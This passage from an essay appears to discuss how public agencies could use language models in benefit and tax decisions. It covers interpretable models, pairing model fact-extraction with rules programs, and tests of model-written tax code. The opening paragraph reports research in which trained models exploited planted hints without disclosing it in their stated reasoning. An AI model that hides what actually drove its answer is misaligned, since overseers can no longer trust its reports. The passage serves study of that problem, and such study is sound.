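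Training can also make reasoning more complete. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first trained a model to state when a hint had influenced it. They then trained it on tasks that rewarded following misleading hints. Afterward, 6 percent of its responses exploited a hint without disclosing it, compared with 88 percent for a model trained without the first step. However, the researchers had planted the hints and could look for them, while an agency doesn't know in advance which remark in a file will sway the model.

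Human officials also leave things out of their reasons, but a court can check whether the reasons they give are enough to support the decision. An agency could hold a model's reasoning to the same standard, but it would then have little need for the model to decide. A rules program can carry out the written steps if they are enough to produce the result. Otherwise, the result also depended on something missing from those steps, and where the law calls for judgment, an official who can answer for that judgment should make it.

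The reasoning is still worth storing because it can alert staff to a fault, such as when a model writes that it has ignored an attachment. But staff can't conclude that the old note had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Language models built to be readable

Some researchers are trying to build language models whose inner workings people can follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI trained models with most of their weights forced to zero. Each part of such a model connects to only a few others, so researchers can isolate the small circuit behind a simple behavior, such as closing quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. On the tasks OpenAI tried, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Disabling only the circuit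 made the model much worse at the task, which is good evidence that the circuit produces the behavior.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and OpenAI had trouble keeping them readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They are far too weak to process a claimant's letters. OpenAI also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the sparse model and an existing ordinary model. This might eventually help to explain single behaviors of a model that an agency already uses.

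*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. The experiments used small models, including one for computer code and one for simple stories. Even if every weight could be explained, there would be far too many explanations for an official to follow.

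Another approach adds a layer of named concepts, as in the concept bottleneck models for images. Chung-En Sun and colleagues built language models of this kind in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). The models sorted texts such as reviews and news articles about as accurately as ordinary ones, and a reader could see which concepts had led to each label. Writing text is harder because a fixed list of concepts can't cover everything a sentence might need. The version that writes therefore also has unnamed units, and a reader can't follow what passes through them.

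The sorting version is the closest of these designs to being ready for public use. A housing office could try it on incoming letters now, if staff checked the concepts against the letters and a wrong label would only delay a reply.

### Dividing the work

An agency doesn't have to wait for a readable language model. It can use an ordinary one to prepare the facts and leave the decision to a program or a person. For the heating subsidy, the model would go through the applicant's documents and fill in a form like this invented one:

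| Input | Value | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $1,450 | Pay slip, page 1, "total for June" | Caseworker confirmed |
| Receives a state pension | Not found | None | Ask the applicant |

Once somebody has confirmed or completed each line, the rules program applies Articles 1 and 2. Anyone with the pay slip can check the income figure, even though nobody can follow how the model found it. The decision record should include the documents, the model's version, each value the model proposed and the name of whoever confirmed or changed it.

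Spain's Supreme Court has begun to divide its work in a similar way, although judges, not a program, decide its cases. On October 1, 2026, the government announced a tool for the court's civil chamber (Ministerio de la Presidencia, *El Ministerio crea una herramienta de IA para el Supremo*, 2026). The tool lists the parties, the subject, the laws cited and the legal arguments from each appeal and its documents. It can also assign groups of cases to different teams. The ministry says the tool "does not decide, resolve or propose judgments" (Infobae, *Justicia crea una herramienta de IA que agilizará la tramitación de recursos*, 2026). It runs on the state's own servers.

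The chamber received 7,279 new cases in the first half of 2026, or about 40 a day. Of these, 6,881 were appeals claiming that a lower court had misapplied the law, and many resembled one another. A tool that groups similar appeals could save judges a lot of repetitive reading.

But organizing a case can influence its outcome. If the tool missed an argument in 1 percent of those appeals, that would be about 69 appeals in six months. A judge who relied on the list might never see the missing argument. An appeal put in the wrong group could also receive an answer meant for a different problem.

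Spanish judges discussed this danger in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, published by a judges' association in August 2026 (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026). Montalbán Losada examines an instruction from the council that governs Spain's judges and separates legitimate support from uses that would hand over the judging itself, perhaps without anyone noticing. Piñeiro Vilas argues that judicial independence must include a judge's real ability to form their own opinion. One practical safeguard would be to send the parties the tool's list of their arguments, because the lawyer who wrote the appeal would notice a missing argument faster than anyone at the court.

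### When a model drafts the rules

Models can also draft the readable program itself, which could save a lot of work. Direct File, the American tax authority's free filing program, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) in *Law And Order*.

Han and colleagues first had language models calculate American tax returns directly. GPT-6 got 38 percent of the 2025 returns completely right, or 66 percent when it could search the web. They then had models write a program from the tax forms and official instructions, with a separate function for each line of a form. Software ran the program on sample returns with known correct values for every line. When a line was wrong, the model rewrote that line's function, and the software ran the samples again. They did the final test on accountant-written returns that had not been used in the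 repairs.

The table shows the share of test returns that each program got completely right. The third column shows the results when the model revised the program as a whole instead of line by line.

| Model and tax year | First draft | Revised as a whole | Revised line by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, 2025 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2025 | 53% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, 2025 | 18% | 38% | 95% |
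| GPT-6, 2024 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2024 | 92% | 77% | 92% |

GPT-6 did far better when it wrote a program than when it calculated the tax itself, though the comparison is rough because the 2025 percentages are consistent with 50 returns for the direct calculations and 40 for the programs. Another advantage of the program is that a tax lawyer can read it. But revising a program sometimes made it worse. For 2024, GPT-6's first draft was perfect, and revising it as a whole introduced mistakes. An agency should therefore rerun all its tests after every change and keep the old version.

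A perfect score also doesn't mean that the program is correct. For 2024, the test returns used nearly 99 percent of the program's lines but only 73 percent of its branches, the alternative paths for different circumstances. The tests couldn't reveal a mistake in the remaining 27 percent, which people in unusual situations depend on.

Han and colleagues therefore checked 50 randomly chosen lines more strictly. For each line, they used an AI coding tool to look for either a proof that Claude Opus 5.5's version and a human-written version agreed on every possible input, or an input on which they differed. The tool proved that the two versions were equivalent for 43 lines. The model was wrong on six of the other seven. On the last, the human-written reference program mistakenly used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions. An agency could compare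 two independently written drafts this way. Its lawyers would then need to examine only the inputs on which the drafts disagree, plus a sample of the rest in case both drafts contain the same misreading.

Tax forms are an easy case because officials have already turned the law into instructions for ordinary people. Statutes require more interpretation. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, translated French tax law into Catala. About 89 percent of the code was syntactically valid, meaning that it followed Catala's grammar, but it could still have contained the wrong limit. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) also found models helpful for translating American tax law into logical rules, but concluded that reliably finding contradictions requires a conventional program that applies those rules.

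Finding a trustworthy standard to test against is difficult too. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) observes that earlier projects mostly compared their code with an agency's own program, a calculator or another encoding of the same law. If the agency has misread the law, code that copies the misreading will pass the test. Decisions that courts have reviewed would make better test cases, though there may be few of them for any one rule.

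### A wrong fact under a perfect rule

Even a perfect program gives the wrong result if the model supplies a wrong fact. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme measured how often this happens, using 100 short invented cases about American taxes and a correct program written by hand. GPT-5 only had to turn each description into facts the program could use, with five similar solved cases as examples. The system calculated the right tax in 86 cases and gave no answer in 5. It calculated the wrong tax in the other 9 and, since the program's rules were correct, those errors came from the facts.

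The division of work still helped, because GPT-5 got 24 cases wrong when it calculated the tax by itself. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But real files are longer and messier than these cases, with bad scans and contradictory documents.

Repeating the extraction is a limited safeguard, because a model can misread the same sentence in the same way each time. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer only if two separate attempts agreed, wrong answers fell from nine to six, but the number of cases without an answer doubled to ten. In the six cases that were still wrong, GPT-5 had reached the same wrong result twice.

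Counting mistakes can also hide how serious they are. With the same rules, GPT-4.1 made eight mistakes and GPT-5 made nine. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what such errors would cost taxpayers in overpaid tax and penalties. Their averages imply a total of about $230 for GPT-5 and over $23,000 for GPT-4.1. An office should therefore measure how much each error changes what someone pays or receives, and whether it reverses a decision.

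The rules program's trace can't reveal these errors. Suppose a claimant writes, "I earned 2,400 rand a month until February", and the model records a current wage of 2,400 rand. The program correctly finds that 2,400 is above the limit of 624, and every step in the trace is valid. A caseworker who follows a pointer to the claimant's sentence can see the word "until", but busy staff have little reason to open the letter when the form is usually right.

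Facts the model misses are harder to catch because there is no sentence to point to. If the model overlooks a pension mentioned on page 3 and records "no", the program will apply the general limit and refuse a pensioner who qualifies. The form should therefore distinguish "no", which needs a source, from "not found", which must lead the program to ask the applicant.

To find out how often the model is wrong, the office could have officials extract the facts from 300 randomly chosen files without seeing the model's version, then compare their versions with the model's. If the model made an error that changed the result in 5 percent of files, the office could estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

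The applicant can catch errors that checking a sample of cases will miss, such as a wrong end date for her last job, and she doesn't need to understand the language model to do so. Before any refusal, the office should send her the list of facts, with the passage each one came from, and ask what is wrong or missing.
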